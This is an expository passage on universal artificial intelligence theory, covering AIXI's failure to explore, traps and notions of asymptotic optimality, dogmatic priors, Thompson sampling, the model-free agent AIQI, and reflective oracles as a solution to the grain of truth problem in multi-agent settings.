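An agent can predict everything it observes correctly and still act badly, because it learns only about the consequences of the actions it takes. Consider again two environments, A and B, where going left always gives a reward of 0.6 and going right gives 0 in A and 1 in B. Suppose the agent is in B but gives B a weight of only 0.1, and it discounts geometrically with $\gamma=0.9$. Going right once and then choosing the better action has an expected value of 0.586, which is less than the 0.6 from always going left, so the agent goes left. It receives 0.6, as predicted, and learns nothing about which environment it is in. Its weights therefore stay the same, and it keeps going left forever, missing 40% of the available reward.

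Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall what AIXI does learn. If $\pi$ is AIXI's policy and $\mu$ the true environment, then with probability 1

$$V_\xi^{\pi}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})\to0.$$

AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy therefore becomes correct. Its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong.

### Traps and notions of optimality

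Some mistakes are permanent. Suppose that in one environment, choosing $\alpha$ as the first action gives a reward of 1 forever and choosing $\beta$ gives 0 forever, and in another environment the two are swapped. An agent that chooses $\alpha$ with probability $p$ has a value of $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second. The best possible value is 1 in both, so its shortfalls in the two environments add up to 1, and at least one is 1/2 or more. Over $m$ steps, the agent's regret in that environment is at least $m/2$. Learning can't help, because the agent has to choose before it receives any information.

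Since no agent can do well in every environment from the start, researchers have proposed weaker standards. Most of them concern the gap between the best possible value and the agent's value from step $t$ onwards, $g_t=V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$:

| Standard | Requirement | Does AIXI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Highest value under the agent's own mixture | Yes, by definition |
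| Pareto-optimal | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Yes |
| Self-optimising | $g_t\to0$ in every environment, whatever actions came before | No |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal | $g_t\to0$ with probability 1 on the agent's own history | No |
| Asymptotically optimal in mean | The expected value of $g_t$ tends to 0 | No |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | The average of $g_1,\dots,g_n$ tends to 0 with probability 1 | No |

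An agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean can keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as their probability tends to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can also keep making them, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither standard implies the other, while strong asymptotic optimality implies both.

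The three asymptotic standards don't measure what the agent has already lost. In the trap above, $g_t$ is zero after the first action, because every policy then gets the same reward. Suppose instead that the agent can wait outside a closed door for a reward of 1/2 per step. In one environment the door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and in the other to 0 forever. An agent that never opens the door has a permanent gap of 1/2 in the first environment. Since an agent can't distinguish the environments without opening the door, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually open it in both. In the second environment it then never gets any reward again, but it still counts as asymptotically optimal.

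No policy is self-optimising for this pair, because the requirement also applies to the history in which the agent has always waited. On that history, let $q$ be the expected share of the remaining discount that falls after the agent opens the door. The agent's value is below optimal by $(1-q)/2$ in one environment and $q/2$ in the other, and at least one of these is 1/4 or more.

### When a Bayes-optimal agent succeeds

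*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that, for any class of environments that has a self-optimising policy, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimising.

The simplest version of the proof uses the average reward over a lifetime of $m$ steps. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy whose average reward approaches the optimum in every environment as $m$ grows, and let $\pi_\xi$ be the Bayes-optimal policy. Then

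$$w_\mu\bigl(V_\mu^*-V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\pi_\xi}\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\bigr).$$

The first inequality holds because no term of the sum is negative, and the second because $\pi_\xi$ maximises the weighted average of the values. The right-hand side tends to zero by assumption, so the gap of $\pi_\xi$ in the true environment also tends to zero. With discounted rewards, the weights change as data arrive, and Hutter also shows that the posterior weight of the true environment does not tend to zero.

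The theorem gives a much weaker bound than the ones for prediction. Its bound on the gap involves dividing by $w_\mu$, which for a 100-bit environment means multiplying by about $10^{30}$. Solomonoff's bound uses only the logarithm of $1/w_\mu$, which is about 69 for the same environment.

The condition holds for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps can act randomly for the first $m^{2/3}$ steps and then follow the best plan for the probabilities it has estimated. If $m$ is a million, the agent explores for 10,000 steps and loses at most 1% of the possible reward by doing so. The errors in its estimates are of a similar order. With discounted rewards, the proof requires the agent's horizon to grow without limit, which happens for $\gamma_t=1/t^2$ but not for geometric discounting. The agent in the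 opening example would eventually go right if it used $1/t^2$, because a single step would become a negligible part of its horizon.

The theorem does not cover AIXI's own class of environments, because that class contains traps and so has no self-optimising policy.

### Why exploration must not stop

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and extended the result to any fixed prior, so choosing better weights does not solve the problem. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea of the proof is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. An untried action can then become better without AIXI ever learning this. In a later version of the work, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents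 with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau maintains that AIXI's behaviour is still the most rational one.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the discounts are computable. In an environment where "up" always gives reward 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, we call a run of "down" long if it covers at least a quarter of the remaining discount, which takes three steps if $\gamma=0.9$. When a long run starts, the policy's value is at least 1/8 below the optimal value, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy starts no long runs after some step $T$.

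A second environment is identical to the first up to step $T$, but after $T$ a long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy receives the same percepts as before and never unlocks this reward, so its value is at most 1/2. Always going down has a value of at least 3/4, so the gap between the two values never falls below 1/4. The second environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program only has to contain the number $T$.

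Weak asymptotic optimality allows exploration, but an agent that looks too far ahead still can't achieve it. With $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, the next $t$ steps account for about half of the remaining discount. Lattimore and Hutter construct environments in which the agent must explore from step $t$ to step $2t$ to find the better reward. The agent may miss this reward if it stops exploring, but if it keeps exploring this way, it spends a fixed fraction of its time doing so.

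### The dogmatic prior

A bad prior can keep AIXI from exploring at all. Leike and Hutter show that, for any computable policy $\pi$, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ unless its prospects are already very poor. They construct it in three steps:

1. Start with any universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first action that $\pi$ would not take, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Since $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ is lower semicomputable.
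3. Use the new mixture $\xi'=\frac12\nu+\frac\varepsilon2\xi$. It is still universal because it gives positive weight to every environment in the class.

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture give its percepts the same probability. The posterior weight of $\nu$ is therefore always

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2}=\frac1{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that leaving $\pi$ means getting no reward forever. Even if it would get the maximum reward in the other 1% of the mixture, leaving would have an expected value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099. So if following $\pi$ has an expected value above 0.01 under $\xi$, AIXI follows it. Because it never deviates, it never gets evidence against its belief about what happens if it leaves.

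For example, suppose $\pi$ predicts the next bit of a sequence correctly only every third time. AIXI with the matching prior then gets an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would get 1/2. The threat works only on an agent that takes future rewards into account, so if AIXI looks just one step ahead, it predicts sequences well under any universal prior.

The same change of prior would do little harm to a predictor. $\xi'$ gives every string at least 0.005 times its old probability, so the total logarithmic loss rises by at most about 7.6 bits, however long the sequence is. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess and can use its errors to correct the prior, whereas AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes.

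For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*. Each program for their machine begins with $m$ random bits, and the machine swaps the agent's two actions at every step where the bit is 1. The agent's choices then don't affect the probabilities of its percepts, so every policy is Bayes-optimal.

These priors also affect the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which scores a policy by its value under a universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same mixture as the measure, but its score can be close to zero if the mixtures differ. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum when the measure uses some suitable mixture.

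### Every policy is Pareto-optimal

Pareto-optimality doesn't depend on a prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto-optimal. If a policy $\pi$ were not, some policy $\tilde\pi$ would do at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would then choose different actions after some history $h'$ that both can reach. But there is an environment that first produces the percepts in $h'$, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action that $\pi$ takes, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

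A program for the environment needs only the finite history $h'$ and one action, so the environment is always computable and belongs to AIXI's class, even if $\pi$ is incomputable. Hutter correctly proved that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, but a policy that always chooses the worst action is Pareto-optimal too.

### Can a better choice of machine help?

One can object that the dogmatic prior comes from an unnatural universal machine. Leike and Hutter agree, and suggest using such cases to narrow down what a natural machine is. One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but they note that one would then have to choose the reference machine.

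Their figures suggest that the requirement would not exclude all dogmatic priors either. The dogmatic machine can simulate the original one with about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is about 7 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. To simulate the dogmatic machine, the original one needs descriptions of itself, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which are all short if $\pi$ is a simple policy such as "do nothing".

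If the environments are restricted to ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon grows without limit learns to act optimally under any prior with positive weights. In general environments, AIXI's success depends on its prior. Orseau's defence of AIXI as rational holds relative to AIXI's beliefs, but it gives no reason to expect good results if those beliefs are badly wrong. Changing how the agent explores is a more promising remedy than searching for the right universal machine.

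### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, explores by acting on randomly chosen hypotheses. Leike and colleagues apply it to any countable class of environments. The agent repeats two steps:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random according to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, which is the number of steps that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount.

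The fractions $\varepsilon_t$ decrease towards zero. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t=0.01$, the agent follows each policy for 44 steps. In the opening example it draws B with probability 0.1 each time, so it takes about ten draws on average to go right and learn which environment it is in.

Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for every environment in the class and every prior with positive weights, including dogmatic ones. The posterior weights settle down over time, and the environments that keep a noticeable weight come to agree on what will happen to the agent. The agent follows the optimal policy of each of these environments with a probability that stays above a positive constant. If two of them disagreed about the results of such a policy, they would also disagree about what will happen to the agent. They must therefore agree about each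 other's optimal policies, so that for a sampled environment $\rho$ and the true environment $\mu$

$$V_\mu^*\;\approx\;V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*}\;\le\;V_\rho^*\;\approx\;V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}.$$

The optimal policy for $\rho$ is therefore nearly optimal for $\mu$. The argument fails for AIXI because AIXI may never try the optimal policy for the true environment.

This version of Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments where a better path opens at step 1 in the first, at step 2 in the second, and so on, plus one environment where it never opens. In that environment, the agent can never rule out that the path will open later, so it keeps checking. It checks less and less often but infinitely many times, and loses some reward each time.

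Thompson sampling can also explore far too much. Suppose arm 1 of a slot machine pays 0.99, one of 100 other arms pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with arm 1 and loses 1 in total compared with the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms and loses about 50. The mixture $\xi$ is in AIXI's class, so giving it a prior weight close to 1 can reduce this loss. The agent then acts like AIXI most of the time and keeps Thompson sampling's asymptotic guarantee.

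### Recovering from mistakes

A guarantee about regret counts everything the agent loses along the way, so it requires an environment without permanent traps. Leike and colleagues call an environment $\nu$ *recoverable* if

$$\sup_\pi\Bigl|\mathbf E_\nu^{\pi_\nu^*}\bigl[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\bigr]-\mathbf E_\nu^{\pi}\bigl[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\bigr]\Bigr|\to0.$$

The first term is the expected future value at step $t$ for an agent that has acted optimally from the start. The second is the expected future value for an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$ and switches to the optimal one at step $t$. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the two for the worst choice of $\pi$ approaches zero as $t$ grows. In the heaven-or-hell trap, this difference is always 1.

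If the environment is recoverable, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so its average loss per step tends to zero. The discounts must be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets these conditions, but its horizon never grows, so the agent would have to recover faster and faster. Discounts of $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ avoid this because their horizon grows. At step 1,000,000, the horizon that covers 99% of the remaining discount is about 9,200 steps, which leaves time to recover but is less than 1% of the agent's age.

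Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. An agent that pulls the wrong one of two arms at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, but with geometric discounting its value falls short of the optimum by at least $1-\gamma$ at each of those steps.

### Other ways to explore

Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for deterministic environments and geometric discounting. The agent usually follows the best policy for the first environment in its list that fits the history. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it starts a burst of about $\log n$ random actions, which adds up to roughly 100 random actions in the first million steps. The bursts eventually grow longer than any fixed horizon, and if the agent's model is seriously wrong, one of them will by chance follow the optimal policy long enough to reveal the error.

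Other agents explore deliberately. BayesExp, which has knowledge-seeking phases, is weakly asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. An optimistic agent acts on the most promising hypothesis it has not ruled out. Sunehag and Hutter prove in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) that such agents are asymptotically optimal for finite and compact classes of environments. For deterministic environments, they also bound the number of steps at which the agent falls short of optimal value by more than a given amount.

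*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, a randomised agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal. Whether such an agent could exist had been an open question. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more, and if its horizon is bounded, its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not apply to Inq because it relies on there being a time step after which the policy never makes a long exploratory run. A randomised agent can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring tends to zero.

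No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because some environments reward only deviations from it. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with a source of random numbers could do better, though they thought it unlikely. A similar construction seems to rule this out. An environment can estimate the program's action probabilities and give a reward of 1 only for the action it estimates to be less likely, so the program's expected reward is little more than 1/2 per step. But Leike proves that a limit-computable agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal, and the limit-computable version of BayesExp is one such agent.

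Exploring more is also riskier. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked whether one should prefer Bayes-optimal agents. The reply was that these agents handle the trade-off between learning and safety less badly, but that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so Bayes-optimality alone doesn't make an agent choose well.

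### An agent without a model of its environment

All the agents above use models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts its own future reward directly. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. It does this with a Bayesian mixture of *return-predictors*, which assign probabilities to this total, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. AIQI then takes the action with the highest expected total, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random instead.

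The predictors learn from past totals, but the total for a given step is known only $H$ steps later. AIQI therefore uses $N$ separate mixtures that take turns, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each mixture handles every $N$-th step, so the total from its previous step is always known by the time it is used again.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning that, with probability 1, the gap $g_t$ eventually stays below any given number greater than $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, it is enough to choose a random action once in 1,000 steps, round to multiples of 0.001, predict 66 steps ahead and use 104 mixtures.

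The proof has three parts. First, by dominance, the mixtures' predictions converge to the true probabilities on AIQI's own history. Because AIQI keeps choosing random actions, every short sequence of actions has positive probability, so the predictions also become accurate for short plans that AIQI does not normally follow. Extra mixtures beyond $H$ allow predictions along these hypothetical plans before the latest totals are known.

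Second, when its predictions are accurate, AIQI's usual action is almost the best one, given how AIQI will act afterwards. Let $\delta$ be the most AIQI could gain by changing only its current action. In the limit, $\delta$ is at most about $2/M+2\eta+2\tau$, where $\eta$ is the share of the discount beyond step $H$. With the settings above, this bound is 0.006.

Third, if no single change helps much, no long plan does either. The gap now is at most $\delta$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected gap one step later. Applying this $L=N-H+1$ times gives a bound of about

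$$\gamma^L+\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}=0.9^{39}+\frac{0.006}{0.1}\approx0.08,$$

which is below the target of 0.1. Kim and Lee use the same method to repair the proof for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that learns models of both its environment and its own behaviour. That proof had relied on unjustified assumptions, which random exploration makes unnecessary.

The main assumption for AIQI is a grain of truth, which means that each mixture must include the true probabilities of the future totals. These probabilities depend on AIQI's own policy, which in turn depends on the mixtures. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, an imagined device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. They also assume geometric discounting, though the result extends to discounts that fall faster.

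The theorem does not bound how long learning takes. With two actions, a particular 39-step plan may have a probability of only about $10^{-129}$, so errors about it could persist for an extremely long time. Constant random exploration also makes traps unavoidable. With the settings above, AIQI would open the door from the earlier example after at most 2,000 steps on average, regardless of its predictions.

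AIQI also depends more than AIXI on which policy produced its history. Hutter's theorem covers histories that another policy generated, but AIQI is not self-optimising. Suppose an earlier policy always wasted the opportunities that action $\alpha$ created. AIQI would learn that low rewards follow $\alpha$ and avoid it, while an agent with a model of the environment could find a better way to continue after $\alpha$.

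## Environments that contain other universal agents

AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments, and a world that contains a second AIXI is not one of them, because no program can compute AIXI. Suppose the first agent observes every action the second one takes. If a lower semicomputable environment produced the same percepts, a program could compute increasing lower bounds on the probability of each possible next percept until one bound passed 1/2, and so determine the second AIXI's next action. No program can do this, so the true environment has no weight in the mixture, and the theorem that AIXI's predictions become accurate does not apply.

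Adding the missing agent to the class doesn't help, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains for two Bayesian players. If player 2 starts to consider player 1's best strategy, player 2's beliefs and own best strategy change. Player 1 may not have considered this new strategy, and adding it changes player 1's best strategy, and so on. The class has to contain from the start the strategies that are optimal for an agent with beliefs over that same class.

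### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in repeated games, in which the same players play one game over and over. They proved that the players converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives positive prior weight to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which players can meet this condition.

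Their example uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperating players get 0.6 each, two defecting players get 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. The class contains the strategies $g_t$, which cooperate until step $t$ or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. It also contains $g_\infty$, which never defects first.

Suppose a player with discount factor 0.9 thinks that the opponent will either defect in this round or never defect first. Cooperating is better if the player assigns the first possibility a probability below 94%. Whatever the player's beliefs, the best reply is to cooperate up to some step and defect from then on. This is again one of the $g_t$, so the class contains its own best replies. But the class is tiny, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016)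 that it loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, the strategy that copies the opponent's last move.

Later results suggested that no large class would work. Wyeth and colleagues summarise a theorem by John Nachbar about repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who must commit first can guarantee less than one who sees the opponent's action. No class of strategies for such a game meets all four of these conditions:

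- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed positive probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic and predicted each other correctly, both would win every round, which is impossible.

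A rational player randomises only between actions of exactly equal value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact in 2001 by adding a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players almost surely don't randomise, fail to learn to predict each other, and don't reach a Nash equilibrium.

### What a reflective oracle answers

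*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two programs that play matching pennies and know each other's code. If each simulates the other, both run forever. A halting oracle would not help, because it answers questions only about programs without an oracle, and each player would now be a program that uses one.

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that may flip coins and consult the same oracle. A query consists of a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and means "does $T$ print 1 on input $x$ with probability above $p$?" The oracle has to follow two rules:

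1. If $T$ prints 1 with probability above $p$, the answer is yes.
2. If $T$ prints 0 with probability above $1-p$, the answer is no.

In all other cases, such as when a machine prints 1 with probability exactly $p$, the oracle may answer yes or no, or choose between them at random.

Now let $T$ be a machine that asks whether it will itself print 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle says yes, $T$ prints 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle says no, $T$ prints 1, so the answer should have been yes. Suppose instead that the oracle says yes with probability $r$. Then $T$ prints 1 with probability $1-r$, and there are three cases:

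- If $r<1/2$, then $1-r$ is above 1/2, and the oracle would have to say yes with certainty.
- If $r>1/2$, then $1-r$ is below 1/2, and the oracle would have to say no with certainty.
- If $r=1/2$, then $T$ prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and any answer is allowed, including a coin flip.

So the oracle has to flip a fair coin. This is consistent because the diagonal argument works only if a machine can reliably contradict the oracle's answer, and it cannot do so when the answer is a coin flip.

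The proof that a single oracle can answer all queries consistently generalises this example. Any table of answer probabilities determines how all the machines behave, and their behaviour determines which answers the rules allow. A reflective oracle is a table whose own answers are among those allowed. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that such a table exists, provided the allowed answers never jump as the table changes. In the example, the required value of $r$ would jump from 1 to 0 at $r=1/2$, but the oracle may randomise there, so every value between 0 and 1 is allowed.

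A machine can use the oracle to estimate another machine's probabilities without simulating it. It asks about $p=1/2$, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. After 20 questions the remaining interval is about a millionth wide. Because neither simulates the other, two machines can estimate each other's probabilities this way without looping forever.

The oracle also turns semimeasures into measures. Suppose $T$ prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle uses a fixed number $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers every query about $T$ as if $T$ printed 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two symbols in a way that is arbitrary but the same for every agent that queries the oracle.

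### Choosing actions with the oracle

Ties between actions make it hard for a program to converge to AIXI's exact choices. With a reflective oracle they are harmless. If two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1, the agent describes a machine that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. It takes $\alpha$ if the answer is yes and $\beta$ if it is no. If $\alpha$ is better, the answer must be yes, and if $\beta$ is better, it must be no. If they are tied, the oracle may say anything, but then either action is optimal.

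Suppose both players in matching pennies choose this way, with player 1 playing heads with probability $r$ and player 2 with probability $s$. For player 1, heads is worth $s$ and tails $1-s$, so the formula gives $s$. For player 2, heads is worth $1-r$ and tails $r$, so it gives $1-r$. If $s$ were 0.6, player 1 would always play heads, and player 2 would then always play tails, which contradicts $s=0.6$. The only consistent solution is $r=s=1/2$, the game's one Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the players' behaviour is a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on the players' queries. The randomness in the players' strategies comes from the oracle's answers.

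### Why a program can converge to such an oracle

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues give a method, which proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program lists all queries and builds larger and larger tables of answers. A table at level $k$ gives the probability of answering yes to each of the first $k$ queries, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$.

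To test a table, the program runs the machines in these queries for $k$ steps, using the table as the oracle. It stops any run that makes a query not in the table, and on each oracle call it discards a little probability to allow for rounding. This gives lower bounds on each machine's probabilities of printing 0 and 1. The table passes if none of its answers conflicts with these bounds. Checking this takes finitely many steps.

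The program then looks for a table at the next level that passes that level's test and differs from the current one only by rounding. If there is none, it goes back and tries another table. Each level has finitely many tables (already about $10^{30}$ at level 10), so the program can return to it only finitely often. It never runs out of tables to try, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass the test at every level. The table at each level therefore eventually stops changing, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle. However, no one can tell at any point whether the program will go back again.

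A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that never halt, but its answers don't necessarily reveal whether a machine halts, because the rules allow any answer about a machine that never prints anything. Leike and colleagues also prove that no machine can decide halting with every reflective oracle. If one could, it would also work with the limit-computable oracle. A machine could then use this ability to compute that oracle's answer about its own behavior and do the opposite with certainty, so no answer to that query would be consistent.

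### A class that contains its own best replies

Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that machines with a fixed reflective oracle can compute. The oracle completes every machine's output to a measure, so a list of all machines is also a list of the strategies in the class. The class includes every computable strategy, and if the oracle is limit-computable, so is every strategy in the class.

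The class also contains a strategy $\zeta$ that dominates all the others and can serve as a Bayesian prior over them. The obvious candidate is a mixture with weights $w_\pi$, but simplicity-based weights sum to less than 1, and predicting with the mixture requires a division that may not be computable even with the oracle. The solution is a machine that refers to itself. Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability that strategy $\pi$ gives to a sequence of actions $x$, with the percepts taken as given. After $x$, the machine prints the action $a$ with probability $\sum_\pi w_\pi\,\pi(xa)/\zeta(x)$, where $\zeta$ is its own completed strategy. It gets $\zeta(x)$ by asking the oracle about its own behaviour on shorter histories. Completion never lowers a probability, so

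$$\zeta(xa)=\zeta(x)\,\zeta(a\mid x)\;\ge\;\zeta(x)\sum_\pi w_\pi\frac{\pi(xa)}{\zeta(x)}\;\ge\;w_\pi\,\pi(xa).$$

A player who models each opponent by $\zeta$ faces an environment that is estimable with the oracle. If the player chooses actions as described above, its best reply is also computable with the oracle, so it belongs to the class. This solves the grain of truth problem. The class can't contain every limit-computable strategy because, by Hutter's classification, no limit-computable prior dominates all limit-computable measures.

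Neither impossibility result rules this out. The class violates Nachbar's third condition, as the following strategy shows. At step $t$, the strategy queries the oracle for the action the $t$-th machine would take, then takes the opposite action. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere in the list of machines, and at the corresponding step the oracle-querying strategy takes an action to which the deterministic strategy gives probability zero.

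Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because it draws payoffs from a continuous distribution, which makes them almost surely incomputable, whereas the payoffs here must be computable. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can choose how to complete non-halting machines, and so can adjust the players' beliefs until two actions are exactly tied. Avoiding the theorem's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the oracle.

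### Bayesian players in known games

In the repeated games of Kalai and Lehrer, each player knows their own payoffs and sees what the others do. Wyeth and colleagues show that if all players use $\zeta$ as their model of the others and reply optimally, then for every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up playing heads about half the time. This happens because each learns to predict the other until neither side of the coin looks better, even though their beliefs and goals don't require them to randomise.

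The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players always defecting is an equilibrium, but patient players can also sustain cooperation.

Leike and colleagues stated this kind of convergence in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, correct and complete it. The earlier paper neither constructed the strategy class that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs nor proved that the theorem's conditions hold. It also claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, but this knowledge is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues also extend reflective oracles from two symbols to any finite alphabet, with separate types for actions and percepts.

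### Thompson samplers in unknown games

If the players don't know the game, Bayesian players can fail even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies with dogmatic priors. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 one third. Each is almost certain that deviating would end its rewards forever, so neither deviates. Yet against the other's current strategy, player 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and player 2 could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

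Thompson sampling avoids this because it keeps exploring. For each player, the game and all the other players form a single environment, which belongs to the class that machines with the oracle can compute. A Thompson sampler is asymptotically optimal in mean on this class, so for any computable game and any $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that a given player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply tends to 1. This holds even if the game is not repeated and the players do not know at the start that other players exist.

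The prior must be estimable and its weights must sum to 1, or the sampler might never finish drawing an environment. This excludes the usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The guarantee covers only histories that occur, because a player can't learn how the others would react to something that never happens.

An agent can play a best reply from now on even if an earlier mistake has reduced the reward it can get. If a Thompson sampler defects once to explore against $g_\infty$, the opponent defects forever. The sampler then gets at most 0.2 per step instead of the 0.6 it could have had, but defecting is now a best reply, so this outcome meets the theorem's criterion for success.

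### The assumption of a shared oracle

All of these results require the players to use the same reflective oracle. Different oracles can lead to different equilibria. Suppose two players win if they choose the same side of a coin. One oracle may make both choose heads, and another may make both choose tails. If each player uses a different oracle, both expect to match, but they choose different sides. In the learning results, a strategy computed with another oracle may lie outside the class, in which case there is no grain of truth.

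Wyeth and colleagues doubt that this assumption can be justified for players in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It also makes sense for an agent that predicts its own behaviour, which can use one oracle for both itself and its environment. If the environment does not use the oracle, the results still hold as long as the environment is in the class.

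The theorems also don't specify how long convergence takes. Dominance limits the players' total prediction error, as it does for M, but the errors can still occur late, and play can take a long time to settle. In practice, the program that approximates the oracle adds further delay because it may still revise its answers. These results show that mutual prediction among universal agents is consistent, which was in doubt, but they don't predict what real agents will do after a given number of rounds.

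### When AIXI predicts its own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. An obvious way to make it part of the world is to apply Solomonoff's M to the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It predicts the next percept using M's conditional probability given the history and the latest action.

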